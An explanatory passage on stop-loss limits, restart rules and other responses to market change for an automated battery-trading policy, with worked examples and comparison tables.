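A stop ends trading when losses reach a set amount. Suppose the battery's owner sets the stop at a drawdown of €400, compared with the €300 expected in a normal year, and checks the result after 100 days. In one case, solar growth has made the market permanently worse, and the policy loses €46 a day. In the other, unusual weather causes the same daily loss for ten days, and then the policy earns €24 a day again. The example ignores random variation.

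| Response | Permanent change | Ten bad days |
|---|---|---|
| No stop | −€4,600 | +€1,700 |
| Stop at €400, no restart | −€414 | −€414 |
| Stop at €400, restart after five profitable days on paper | −€414 | +€1,626 |

The stop takes effect on day 9 in both cases. It saves €4,186 if the change is permanent and costs €2,114 if it is temporary. An owner who could not restart should use it only if a loss of this size comes from a permanent change more than about a third of the time. The equity funds that sold just before the rebound of August 2007 were in the temporary case, where stopping costs money.

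The restart rule removes most of that cost. While the battery is idle, the owner calculates what the policy would have earned each day at recorded prices, and resumes trading after five profitable days. This calculation works for a battery too small to affect prices, but a large trader would also have to guess how the market would have responded to its trades. If daily profits varied randomly, the owner would sometimes restart too early and lose more, or wait longer than necessary.

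### What each response needs in advance

| Response | What the owner must know or have before the change | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Several policies with a selector | A policy that suits the new market, and a signal that identifies it | Every policy loses, or the selector trusts an old pattern |
| Fallback with a guarantee | A baseline whose results will stay acceptable | The baseline also does badly |
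| Retraining | Roughly how fast the market can change, to choose the window | New data are too scarce, or the change reverses |
| Position and loss limits | How large a loss is normal and how much is affordable | The loss is temporary, or comes in one jump |

Limits require the least foresight because they respond to a loss whatever its cause, while selectors require the most because someone must include the right policy before there is any evidence for it. But limits earn nothing in the new market, so an owner who wants to keep trading has to combine them with another response. With the 728-day window, for example, retraining alone would leave the battery losing money for 206 days. Adding the €400 stop would end those losses on day 9 and save about €9,000 while the new data accumulated.
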